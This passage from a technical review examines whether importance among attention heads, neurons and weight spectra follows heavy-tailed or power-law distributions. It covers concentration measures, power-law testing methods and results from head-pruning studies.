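The tail exponent $\alpha$ also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean, which requires $\alpha > 1$, and a finite variance, which requires $\alpha > 2$. Any real set of scores has a finite average, but if the distribution's mean is infinite, that average tends to keep growing as one adds components. A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean and variance, however wide it is.

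Two other distributions are common alternatives to the power law. In a stretched exponential, the chance of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-\lambda x^{\beta}}$, which gives a heavy tail when $\beta$ is below 1. A power law with a cutoff, or truncated power law, multiplies the power-law density by $e^{-\lambda x}$. It looks like a power law up to scores of about $1/\lambda$ and then falls exponentially, so strictly speaking it has no heavy tail.

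### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the sum of the $k$ largest scores divided by the total. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Three other common measures, for $n$ scores $x_i$ with shares $p_i = x_i/\sum_j x_j$, are the Gini coefficient $G$, the normalised entropy $H$ and the participation ratio $R$:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i} \qquad H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln n} \qquad R = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

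$H$ runs in the opposite direction to $G$, from 1 when all scores are equal to 0 when one component has the entire total. $R$ is roughly the number of components that share the total. It equals $n/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$, where $\mathrm{CV}$ is the coefficient of variation, so for a given $n$, $R$ and $\mathrm{CV}$ contain the same information.

In the earlier example, two heads have a score of 40 and eight have a score of 2.5. The coefficient of variation is 1.5, $G$ is 0.60, $H$ is 0.64 and $R$ is 3.1.

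The next table compares the three distributions for a very large number of components.

| Measure | Exponential | Log-normal, $\sigma=1$ | Pareto, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 20% | 52% | 56% | 45% |
| Share of the top 1% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 10% |
| Share of the top 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.0 | 1.3 | infinite |

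The top fraction $q$ holds a share $q(1-\ln q)$ of the total under an exponential distribution and $q^{1-1/\alpha}$ under a Pareto distribution. The top fifth therefore holds $0.2 \times 2.61 = 0.52$ of the total under the exponential and $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$ under a Pareto with $\alpha = 2$.

Of the three distributions, the Pareto is the least concentrated by the Gini coefficient and the share of the top 20%, but it has the largest shares in the top 1% and the top 0.1%. It is low on the first two measures because its lower end is quite even. With $\alpha = 2$, the minimum score is half the mean, so no component is close to zero. Under the exponential distribution, 39% of components score less than half the mean. Many weak components raise the Gini coefficient, so a high value is not a sign of a heavy tail.

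*HydraHead* found an average Gini coefficient of 0.62 within layers. A Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of about 1.3 would give this value, but so would a log-normal distribution with $\sigma$ of about 1.24, or a layer of 16 heads in which four equal heads hold 87% of the total and the other twelve share the rest equally.

Some measures also involve a choice that changes the result. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) apply normalised entropy to the Shapley values of neurons. Entropy requires positive shares, and some Shapley values are negative, so the researchers square every value first. Squaring makes importance look more concentrated, lowering $H$ from 0.64 to 0.34 for the ten heads above. It also halves the exponent of a power-law tail, because $x^2$ exceeds $y$ only if $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{y}$.

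Dixit and colleagues divide by $\ln n$ to make the measure independent of the number of neurons, but this only partly works. Even without squaring, scores from the same exponential distribution give an $H$ of about 0.92 for 144 components and 0.95 for 11,008. A small difference in $H$ between networks of different sizes may therefore come from the number of components rather than from how the work is distributed among them.

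### Why a straight line is weak evidence

The traditional way to look for a power law is to rank the scores from largest to smallest and plot score against rank, with both axes logarithmic. In a sample of $n$ scores from a Pareto distribution, about $n(x/x_{\min})^{-\alpha}$ of them exceed $x$, so the score at rank $r$ is roughly

$$x_r \approx x_{\min}\left(\frac{n}{r}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

A power law gives a straight line with slope $-1/\alpha$ on the plot. Other distributions give a curve, but over a short range a gentle curve is hard to distinguish from a line. On a log-log plot of the log-normal density, for example, the slope steepens by $2.3/\sigma^2$ with every tenfold increase in score. This change is 2.3 for $\sigma = 1$, which is easy to see, but only 0.26 for $\sigma = 3$.

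A roughly straight line on logarithmic axes isn't enough to identify a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal distribution and an exponential distribution, and all three look roughly straight on these axes. Calculating $R^2$, the share of the variance that a fitted line explains, doesn't help much, because it is usually high for distributions that aren't power laws too. In a rank plot, neighbouring points also depend on nearly the same data, so they deviate from the line together and the plot looks smoother than it would with independent measurements.

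The slope of the line can also be a poor estimate of the exponent. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5. Fitting a line to a log-log histogram gave 1.39 with bins of equal width, and 1.19 with bins that widened in proportion to the values. Fitting a line to the ranked values gave 2.487, which is close but differs from the true value by more than 40 times the calculated standard error of 0.0003. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also finds in a simulation that straight-line fits tend to give wrong exponents, and recommends maximum likelihood instead.

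### The test, step by step

Clauset and colleagues replace the straight line with a four-step procedure. The first step is to choose the cutoff $x_{\min}$, since a power law usually holds only for the largest values. A cutoff that is too low makes the exponent wrong, because the fit includes values that don't follow the power law, and one that is too high discards useful data. The procedure fits a power law to the values above each possible cutoff and keeps the cutoff with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. In a deliberately difficult simulation, this worked well with about 1,000 or more values above the true cutoff.

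The second step is to estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. For the $n$ values above the cutoff, the tail exponent and its standard error are

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(x_i/x_{\min})} \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\hat\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The formula works because the logarithms of $x_i/x_{\min}$ follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$, so the exponent is one divided by their average. For example, suppose five heads score 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8 times the cutoff. The logarithms sum to 4.46, which gives a tail exponent of 5/4.46 = 1.12, with a standard error of 0.50. Without the top head, the estimate would be 1.68.

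This formula gives an exponent for any data, so the third step is to check whether the power law is plausible. The researcher generates many artificial datasets that follow the fitted power law above the cutoff and resemble the real data below it. If 30 of 144 real scores lie above the cutoff, each artificial score is drawn from the power law with probability 30/144, and is otherwise picked at random from the real scores below the cutoff. The researcher then fits a power law to each artificial dataset from scratch and measures the dataset's distance from that fit. The p-value is the fraction of artificial datasets that are farther from their own fits than the real data is from its fit. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less, and they recommend about 2,500 artificial datasets for a p-value accurate to two decimal places.

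A high p-value means only that the data don't rule out a power law, so the last step compares the power law with rival distributions. For each score above the cutoff, the researcher takes the log of its density under the best-fitting power law and subtracts the log of its density under the best-fitting rival. If the sum of these differences is positive, the power law fits better, and if it is negative, the rival does. A sum close to zero could be due to chance, so the test divides the sum by $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation of the differences.

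Sample size matters a great deal. Suppose the power law fits better by an average of 0.02 per score, with a standard deviation of 0.3. For 30 scores, the sum is 0.6, which is only 0.37 standard errors from zero. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 70% of the time. For 3,000 scores, the sum is 60, or 3.7 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. About 600 scores would be enough to reach the 10% significance level.

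Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that people had suggested might follow power laws. The power law was plausible for 17, but they considered it truly convincing for only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. City sizes passed the third step easily, with a p-value of 0.76. But the power law covered only 580 of 19,447 places, those with more than about 52,000 inhabitants, and a log-normal distribution fitted these just as well. A log-normal distribution could be ruled out for only one of the 24 datasets, the sizes of web downloads, and a power law was ruled out there too.

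### Too few heads

If a power law held for the top fifth of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, there would be about 30 points to fit. A tail exponent of 1.5 (a density exponent of 2.5) would then have a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{30} = 0.27$. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.96 to 2.04, which includes values that imply an infinite mean and values that imply a finite variance. The true uncertainty is larger, because this formula treats the cutoff as known. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would require 900 points in the tail, or 4,500 heads if the tail again made up a fifth of them.

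Testing whether the distribution is a power law is even harder than estimating its exponent. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of up to 100 values from log-normal and exponential distributions gave average p-values above 0.1, so the test typically failed to reject a power law, even for the exponential, which has no heavy tail. Every value in those samples was above the cutoff, whereas only 30 of the 144 heads would be. A study of a model this size can measure how concentrated importance is, but can't establish that it follows a power law across the heads.

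Larger models have more attention heads, and any model has far more neurons than heads, so one can at least test the claim that the influence of neurons follows a power law.

### Noise, negative scores and pooling

Ablation scores also contain measurement error, which matters most for scores near zero. Suppose estimating the loss on a limited amount of text gives each score an error of about 0.001. This barely affects a head that scores 0.5, but a measured score of 0.001 could easily belong to a head with no effect. Researchers can estimate the error by repeating the ablations on different text, and the cutoff should be well above it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance doesn't account for measurement error, so the automatically chosen cutoff may fall among scores that are mostly error.

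Dividing one noisy quantity by another can create a power-law tail even if neither quantity has a heavy tail. Suppose a researcher divides each head's ablation effect by its direct effect, to see how much of the damage self-repair prevents. The ratio becomes very large when the direct effect is close to zero. If the direct effects are spread about evenly near zero, and the ablation effects don't shrink along with them, the chance that the ratio exceeds a large $x$ is proportional to $1/x$, which is a power-law tail with an exponent of 1.

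If a researcher fits the positive and negative scores separately, the two tails may have different shapes. Measures of concentration also need care, because negative scores can push the Gini coefficient outside the range from 0 to 1. The coefficient is 2.67, for example, for three heads with scores of 3, −1 and −1.

To get enough points, researchers often pool scores from all layers, but the layers may differ in their average importance. Suppose that within each layer the scores follow an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$, and that $\lambda$ varies between layers according to a gamma distribution with density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-b\lambda}$. The chance that a pooled score exceeds $x$ is then the average of $e^{-\lambda x}$ over all the layers:

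$$P(X > x) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda x}\, \frac{b^{\alpha}\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-b\lambda}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, d\lambda = \left(1+\frac{x}{b}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

For large $x$, the distribution of head scores pooled across layers is a power law with tail exponent $\alpha$, although no single layer has a heavy tail. The top heads are as important as their scores indicate, but the heavy tail comes from differences between layers and doesn't require any head to be exceptional within its own layer. One check is to divide each score by its layer's average and see whether the heavy tail remains.

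### Large weights and important weights

Several studies report heavy-tailed weights. This does not show that importance is heavy-tailed, because a large weight can have little effect on the output if its input is usually near zero or if later layers don't use the result.

One can even change the sizes of the weights without changing what the network does. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) shows this with a network of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights into a layer of these neurons by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output exactly the same. The same rescaling works on a single neuron. One could therefore choose a different factor for each neuron, some of them enormous, and give the network heavy-tailed weights without changing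 any ablation score.

In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, Dixit and colleagues compared each neuron's importance, measured by Shapley value, with the average absolute size of the weights into and out of it. When training included no penalty on large weights, the correlation was close to zero in networks with about 50 neurons, roughly the minimum for the task, and rose as they added neurons. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights made the correlation high at every network size. How well weight size indicates importance therefore depends on the network's size and how it was trained.

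*Basic facts about language models during training*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, examines how the weights of five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights each, changed over 142 checkpoints. All the weights started with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The distribution of the MLP weights changed within the first few thousand of about 140,000 training steps, and that of the weights that compute queries, keys and values changed at around step 20,000. Both came to resemble a logistic distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a Gaussian. The weights that write the attention heads' results into the residual stream remained mostly Gaussian.

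A logistic distribution has exponential tails, so it isn't heavy-tailed by the definition used here. However, the most extreme weights lay further out than a logistic distribution would predict, and Conjecture found that a power law never fitted particularly well either. Most of the weights looked Gaussian, and a few outliers were too large even for the fitted power law. These conclusions come from histograms, plots and preliminary fits rather than a formal test, but they suggest that a large network can have some extreme weights without the whole distribution following a simple formula.

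### Heavy-tailed spectra

Other researchers look for power laws in the spectrum of a weight matrix. A matrix $W$ stretches some directions of its input more than others, and its singular values measure how much. Their squares are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$. Each eigenvalue belongs to a direction that usually mixes many neurons, so a spectrum isn't a list of scores for individual heads, neurons or weights.

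The singular values of a weight matrix can also have a quite different distribution from the individual weights. One can build a matrix from any set of singular values and random directions. If many of the singular values contribute, each weight is a sum of many small terms, so the weights look Gaussian even if the singular values follow a power law.

Conjecture plotted the singular values of the Pythia models' weight matrices against rank on logarithmic axes. The singular values of the MLP matrices developed a shape like a power law by the first checkpoint after training began and kept it. Those of the attention output matrices stayed close to those of a random Gaussian matrix. The query, key and value matrices developed a few unusually large singular values in some layers, and those layers differed between models. This kind of plot has all the weaknesses of the straight-line test described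 above.

The theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation treats these spectra as a sign of how well a network has learned. It holds that training creates correlations between the weights, which give the eigenvalues a heavy tail. Its proponents fit a power law to the eigenvalues of each layer and regard a density exponent between 2 and 6 as a sign of good training. They take values below 2 to indicate overfitting and values above 6 to indicate underfitting. Part of the theory's appeal is that it requires only the weights and no data.

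*AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to adjust weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. It applies the maximum-likelihood formula to the largest half of the eigenvalues in each matrix, regardless of how they are distributed, and shrinks matrices with lighter tails more strongly. In Llama models, the query and key matrices had heavier tails than the MLP matrices. At the setting where ordinary weight decay performed best, the method lowered the perplexity of a model with a billion weights from 14.66 to 14.55.

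This improvement doesn't depend on the eigenvalues following a power law. The method uses only how each matrix's exponent compares with the others, so any rough measure of the tail might work. When the cutoff is fixed in advance, the exponent is weak evidence about the type of distribution. An exponential distribution has no heavy tail, yet the same formula applied to the largest half of a big sample from one would give a density exponent of about 2.3, inside the supposedly good range of 2 to 6.

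### The 2026 eigenvalue test

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared the power law with its rivals for the eigenvalues of 345 layers, using likelihood ratios and a significance level of 5%. Two of the models, ResNet34 and ViT, recognise images. The other three, GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B, are language models. Adding up their results for the five models gives these totals:

| Rival to the power law | Layers favouring the power law | Layers favouring the rival | Inconclusive |
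|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 34 | 9 | 302 |
| Log-normal | 0 | 20 | 325 |
| Power law with cutoff | 0 | 50 | 295 |
| Stretched exponential | 3 | 23 | 319 |

About 90% of the comparisons were inconclusive. The power law never beat the log-normal distribution, and almost all of its wins were against the exponential. Even that comparison was inconclusive in 302 of 345 layers, so for most layers the test didn't show that the tail was heavier than exponential. Most of the evidence for a log-normal distribution came from the image models. In the language models, the test favoured it in only 3 of 258 layers.

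The zero in the third row is weak evidence against a power law, because a plain power law can't win that comparison. It is a special case of a power law with a cutoff, so the version with a cutoff always fits at least as well. An inconclusive result also doesn't count against a power law, since there may be too few eigenvalues in the tail. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that the evidence isn't sufficient to support a power law, which is a weaker claim than having refuted one.

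They had much more data for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They trained it 100 times and combined each layer's eigenvalues across the runs, which gave 51,200 values for each of the first five layers and 1,000 for the last. In all six layers, the log-normal distribution, the stretched exponential and the power law with a cutoff each fitted significantly better than the plain power law. The plain power law fitted better than the exponential in the first five layers. The tails in these five layers appear to be heavier than an exponential tail but not to follow a pure power law.

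Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested whether the exponent is related to performance. They replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random values, ten times for each layer. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, this often barely changed the loss, although it moved the exponents of many of these layers far outside the range of 2 to 6. The rank correlation between the exponent and performance after the replacement was −0.04 in GPT-2 and −0.13 in GPT-2 Large. They also trained the digit network while holding the exponents at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy.

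## Do a few attention heads do most of the work?

Researchers have been scoring and pruning attention heads since 2019, and people often cite the results as evidence that a few heads account for most of a model's performance. The reported percentages are hard to compare because researchers removed heads in different ways, accepted different drops in performance, and in some studies retrained the model as they pruned.

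### The early pruning studies

The earliest of these studies are from 2019, when machine translation was a leading use of transformers. A translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Some of its heads attend within the source sentence, some within the translation, and some from the translation to the source. Researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

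Michel and colleagues tested an English-to-French translation model with a BLEU score of 36.05 and 16 heads of each type in each of six layers. Removing a single encoder head had a significant effect for only eight of the 96. In their published scores for all 96, removal lowered BLEU in 22 cases, made no difference to two decimal places in 3, and raised it in 71. The four most damaging removals lowered BLEU by 0.53, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.31. Those four heads, 4% of the total, account for 58% of the summed damage from the 22 harmful removals.

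The count leaves out the 71 small improvements, which total 5.12 BLEU, twice the total damage of 2.56. These effects don't simply add up. If they did, deleting all 96 heads would improve the translations by 2.56 BLEU, but reducing just the first encoder layer to its single best head lowered the score by 1.31 BLEU. The scores are also very weak evidence about the tail. Only eight heads lowered the score by at least 0.1 BLEU when removed, and the maximum-likelihood formula gives them a tail exponent of 1.34 with a standard error of 0.47, which is compatible with almost any kind of heavy tail.

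Michel and colleagues then removed all but one head from one layer at a time. In most layers of the translation model, one head was enough. The main exception was the decoder's last layer of heads that attend to the source sentence, where keeping only the best head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points. They repeated the test on a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the change in accuracy was not statistically significant in any of its 12 layers.

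The model as a whole needs more than one head per layer. Michel and colleagues removed heads from all layers together, 10% at a time, starting with those that had the lowest gradient scores. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that. Other layers can apparently compensate for a layer with one head left, but only while they are intact. The type of head also mattered. In the translation model, BLEU was still around 30 with only a fifth of the self-attention heads left in either the encoder or the decoder, but removing more than 60% of the heads that attend from the decoder to the source made performance collapse.

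Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, reported a much more extreme result. They multiplied the output of each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model by a gate $g_i$, which could close completely, and then continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{48} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads. The pruned model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with 10 of the 48 heads on a standard translation benchmark, and within 0.25 BLEU with 4 heads on film subtitles.

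The surviving heads had recognisable functions. Some attended to the previous or next word at least 90% of the time. Others linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. A model reduced to 17 heads still had all of these functions.

The results from Voita and colleagues are good evidence that a translation encoder can work with a few specialised heads. They are weaker evidence about how the original encoder divided up the work, because the encoder kept training while the gates on its heads closed, so the remaining heads could take over from those being removed. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder to stop the work from moving there. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the results show which heads survived but not whether one of them matters ten times as much as another.

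In 2020, *On the Weak Link between Importance and Prunability of Attention Heads* found that removing heads at random often worked as well as removing those ranked least important, which casts doubt on the rankings. The result is also hard to reconcile with a small set of indispensable heads. If ten of BERT's 144 heads were indispensable, removing 20% at random would spare all ten only about one time in ten. Random pruning is likely to be harmless only if most heads contribute little or the remaining heads can make up for those removed.

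### OPT-66B

The largest of the older studies, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, a 2022 language model from Meta with 4,608 heads, 72 in each of its 64 layers. The researchers tested the model on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt. For each task and number of examples, they ranked the heads by gradient score and removed them in steps of 10%, lowest first, without retraining.

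Removing up to about 70% of the heads changed average accuracy little. The researchers also ranked all 64 MLPs by the effect of removing each one, but could remove only about 20% of them before accuracy fell with no examples in the prompt, and about 10% with examples. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLPs together lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points with no examples.

The 70% figure comes from ranking the heads separately for each task, so the heads removed for one task could be important for another. When the researchers tested three tasks using rankings from other tasks, accuracy barely changed with up to 50% of the heads removed. Beyond that, it fell sharply on two of the three under the ranking from ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of damage. A model that barely beats guessing has little accuracy to lose, and on two of the tasks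 accuracy with no examples was higher after 70% of the heads were removed. If removing heads made the model less confident in the correct answers but still left them ranked above the wrong ones, accuracy would not change.

Still, the same heads tended to be important for different tasks. All the rankings were positively correlated. Two of the commonsense tasks correlated most weakly with ReCoRD, at 0.13, but their top 30% of heads still overlapped with ReCoRD's by 71% and 76%, compared with 30% for random rankings. A ranking averaged over the 14 tasks also worked nearly as well on a separate set of maths questions as the ranking made from those questions, though it worked less well on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

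These results support the claim that importance for such tasks is concentrated in a minority of heads. That minority is still large in number, since 30% of OPT-66B's heads is 1,382.

### What a pruning curve can show

Suppose the effects of removing heads simply added up, and let $x_{(1)} \le x_{(2)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ be the scores of $n$ heads from lowest to highest. Removing the lowest fraction $f$ would then do damage of

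$$D(f) = \sum_{i \le fn} x_{(i)}$$

If this curve is flat up to $f = 0.7$, the lowest 70% of the scores add up to almost nothing. The flat part doesn't show how the other 30% compare with each other. They could all be equal, or one could be a thousand times as large as the next largest.

The steep part of the curve depends on the top scores, but it is hard to interpret. Each 10% step in OPT-66B removes about 460 heads, so the ten most important heads are removed along with 450 others. By then the model has lost most of its heads, and its accuracy may be close to guessing. Because of self-repair and redundancy, the damage from removing a head also depends on which heads are already gone.

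A flat start even counts against one simple kind of power law, the Pareto distribution. Its minimum score is above zero, so its weakest members still contribute something. If the scores of all the heads followed a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 2, the lowest 70% would hold $1 - 0.3^{1/2} = 45\%$ of the total. With an exponent of 1.16, which gives an 80/20 split, they would hold 15%. For them to hold only 5%, the exponent would have to be about 1.04. A power law could still describe the most important heads, but showing that most heads can be removed only tells us about the less important ones.

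*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a network in which most heads can be redundant even though importance is not heavy-tailed among the rest. It analyses a simplified attention layer that must use several hidden features to find the one relevant token in a sequence. With two modified versions of softmax, the trained layer needs about one head per feature. A layer with $H$ heads and $F$ features can therefore lose roughly $H - F$ heads without much harm. With 64 heads and 8 features, that would be 56 heads, or 88%. If the features are equally useful, the remaining eight heads should be about equally important. In this model, the fraction of heads one can prune depends on how many spare heads the designer included.

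### Inactive heads in newer models

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how many heads are idle at any one time. They tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. For each input, they chose a new set of heads and set those heads' outputs to zero, rather than deleting the same heads every time.

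To choose the heads, they compared 12 scoring functions, with a thirteenth in an appendix. There are six basic measurements:

- the average attention to the first token;
- how narrowly the head focuses its attention;
- the length of the first token's value vector;
- the average length of all the value vectors;
- the length of the head's output at the last token;
- the average length of its output over all tokens.

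Each measurement also has a version that divides a head's score by the average for its layer, which helps because raw sizes differ greatly between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 may be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

The table shows how many heads, on average across the models, could be set to zero while accuracy on three multiple-choice tests stayed within 1% of the original.

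| Test | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 10.0% | 21.4% |

On MMLU, the best of the other scores allowed between 5.8% and 20.6%, depending on the model. The average output length relative to the layer was the best single score for 8 of the 14 models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that a head's output is a better guide than its attention pattern, which fits the earlier point that a sink doesn't always make a head idle.

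The scores often disagreed about which heads were idle. In Llama-3.1-8B, each score marked about 10% of the 1,024 heads as potentially inactive. The two scores that agreed most shared about 73% of their marked heads (a Jaccard index of 0.58). The score based on attention to the first token shared less than 19% of its marked heads with any other score, except its own layer-adjusted version. About 10% would be expected by chance.

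The 12% share of removable heads is much smaller than the 70% in OPT-66B. Part of the difference comes from the tolerance, since a 1% limit is stricter than looking for the point where a curve bends. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also looked for heads with small outputs, so they could have missed heads with large outputs that no later layer uses, and they never tried to remove more than about 30% of heads. For both reasons, their figure is closer to a lower bound on the share of unnecessary heads. However, the table uses whichever score did best for each model on that test, so the second column is somewhat optimistic. OPT-66B may also be unusual. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* suggests that large language models may be undertrained for learning from examples, and a model that has learned to use fewer of its heads would be easier to prune.

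This study is relevant only to concentration, one of the three claims about importance, and gives it limited support. It shows that some heads contribute almost nothing on a given input, but not that the other 88% contribute unequally. Because the idle heads change from one input to the next, importance averaged over many inputs is probably more even than importance on a single input. For example, a head that is idle on half of the inputs and contributes 0.02 on the rest averages 0.01.

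### Induction heads and function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two groups of heads that researchers had separately proposed to explain how a model learns from examples in its prompt. Induction heads copy from earlier in the text, while function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding that representation while the model processes a prompt without examples can make it perform the task.

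Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion weights, on both functions. For the induction score, they gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how much attention the head paid to the token that an induction head would copy. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the output of head $a$ with its average $\bar a^t$ over correct prompts for task $t$, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer $y$:

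$$S(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. This tests sufficiency, whereas ablation tests necessity.

The induction heads and the function-vector heads were each the top 2% of heads on their respective score, about 20 heads in Pythia-6.9B. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. The scores were still related. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

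Yin and Steinhardt then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, consistent with earlier claims about their importance, but much of this effect came from heads that also scored high as function-vector heads. When they left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy when they kept the top induction heads.

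In models with more than 345 million weights, the result reversed when in-context learning was measured as Olsson and colleagues had measured it, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Removing induction heads then did more damage than removing function-vector heads. Which group matters more therefore depends on whether in-context learning means performing a task from examples or predicting ordinary text better as the text goes on.

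This is evidence that a particular ability is concentrated in a few heads, since removing a small, well-chosen group damages it far more than removing the same number at random. It doesn't show how unequal the heads within that group are. Yin and Steinhardt mention a "long tail", but they mean the many heads that score low on both functions, whereas the tail of a heavy-tailed distribution contains the highest values.

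### Scores for one task and effects on average loss

A score for a single narrow operation tends to look more skewed across heads than the same heads' effect on average loss. One example is successor heads, which promote the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "four" after "three".

Suppose that removing the best successor head raises the loss on tokens that continue a series by 0.8, and removing the next-best head instead raises it by 0.1. If one token in 500 continues a series, these effects add 0.0016 and 0.0002 to the average loss. The ratio is still eight, because both effects are divided by 500. But the heads also do other work, which changes the ratio. If losing that work adds another 0.005 to the average loss for each head, the totals are 0.0066 and 0.0052, and the best successor head is only about 1.3 times as important as the other.

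There is also a selection effect, because a researcher who tests every head for one operation and reports the highest score has picked the most unusual head for that operation. Averaging over many operations partly evens out such peaks. If a head's scores on 14 equally important tasks were independent draws from the same exponential distribution, the coefficient of variation of its average score would be $1/\sqrt{14} = 0.27$, compared with 1 for a single task. Head scores in OPT-66B were positively correlated across tasks, so averaging would reduce the variation less than this.

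Averaging over tasks could make importance much less concentrated without removing a power-law tail, if one existed. If a head's scores on different tasks are independent and have power-law tails with the same exponent, their sum has that exponent too. This is because a very large sum almost always comes from one very large score, so the chance that the sum over $K$ tasks exceeds a large $x$ is about $K$ times the chance for one task.

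If 1,000 scores came from an exponential distribution, the highest would practically never be eight times the second highest, so the eightfold gap is evidence against that distribution. In a sample from a power law with tail exponent $\alpha$, the chance that the highest score is more than $r$ times the second highest is $r^{-\alpha}$. The chance of a gap larger than eightfold is therefore 1 in 8 when $\alpha = 1$ and 1 in 64 when $\alpha = 2$. But the gap doesn't establish a power law, because it could also arise if one head were specialised and the other 999 did something else. This explanation seems more natural for an operation as specific as counting, and it doesn't require a heavy tail.

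### Each head's share of total attention

The widest survey of heads so far is an October 2026 study of 67 models with between 0.27 and 117 billion weights. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, calculate each head's share of the model's total attention, after weighting attention by the size of what the head writes. For a text of $n$ tokens, the share of head $h$ is

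$$p_h = \frac{W_h}{\sum_j W_j}, \qquad W_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\sum_{s \le t} A^{(h)}_{s,t}\, \lVert W_O^{(h)} v_s \rVert$$

where $A^{(h)}_{s,t}$ is the attention that the head pays from position $t$ to position $s$, and $W_O^{(h)} v_s$ is the vector it would add to the stream if it attended only to $s$. Attention to a sink with a tiny value vector therefore counts for very little. The published shares are approximate, because every head in a layer was assigned the layer's average value length.

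The shares hardly depend on the text. Across 170 documents from 17 kinds of source, a model's shares on one document had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with its average shares on the others. The pattern does differ between models with different architectures. Their heads don't correspond, so Maiorca and colleagues grouped the heads into ten bins by depth to compare them, and found a correlation of 0.37. The correlation between a model and a further-trained version of it was 0.99.

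This is consistent with the finding that idle heads vary from one input to the next, because a head's rank in the whole model can stay nearly the same even if its output on some inputs falls below the threshold for being idle.

The study gives some support to the idea that heads are uneven, because it suggests that the differences between them come from the model rather than from the test data. It doesn't show how large the differences are, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the heads. Squaring every share would make the distribution far more concentrated but leave the correlation unchanged. The shares also measure activity rather than importance. $W_h$ adds up the lengths of vectors, so two heads that write opposite vectors and cancel each other out would both get large shares.

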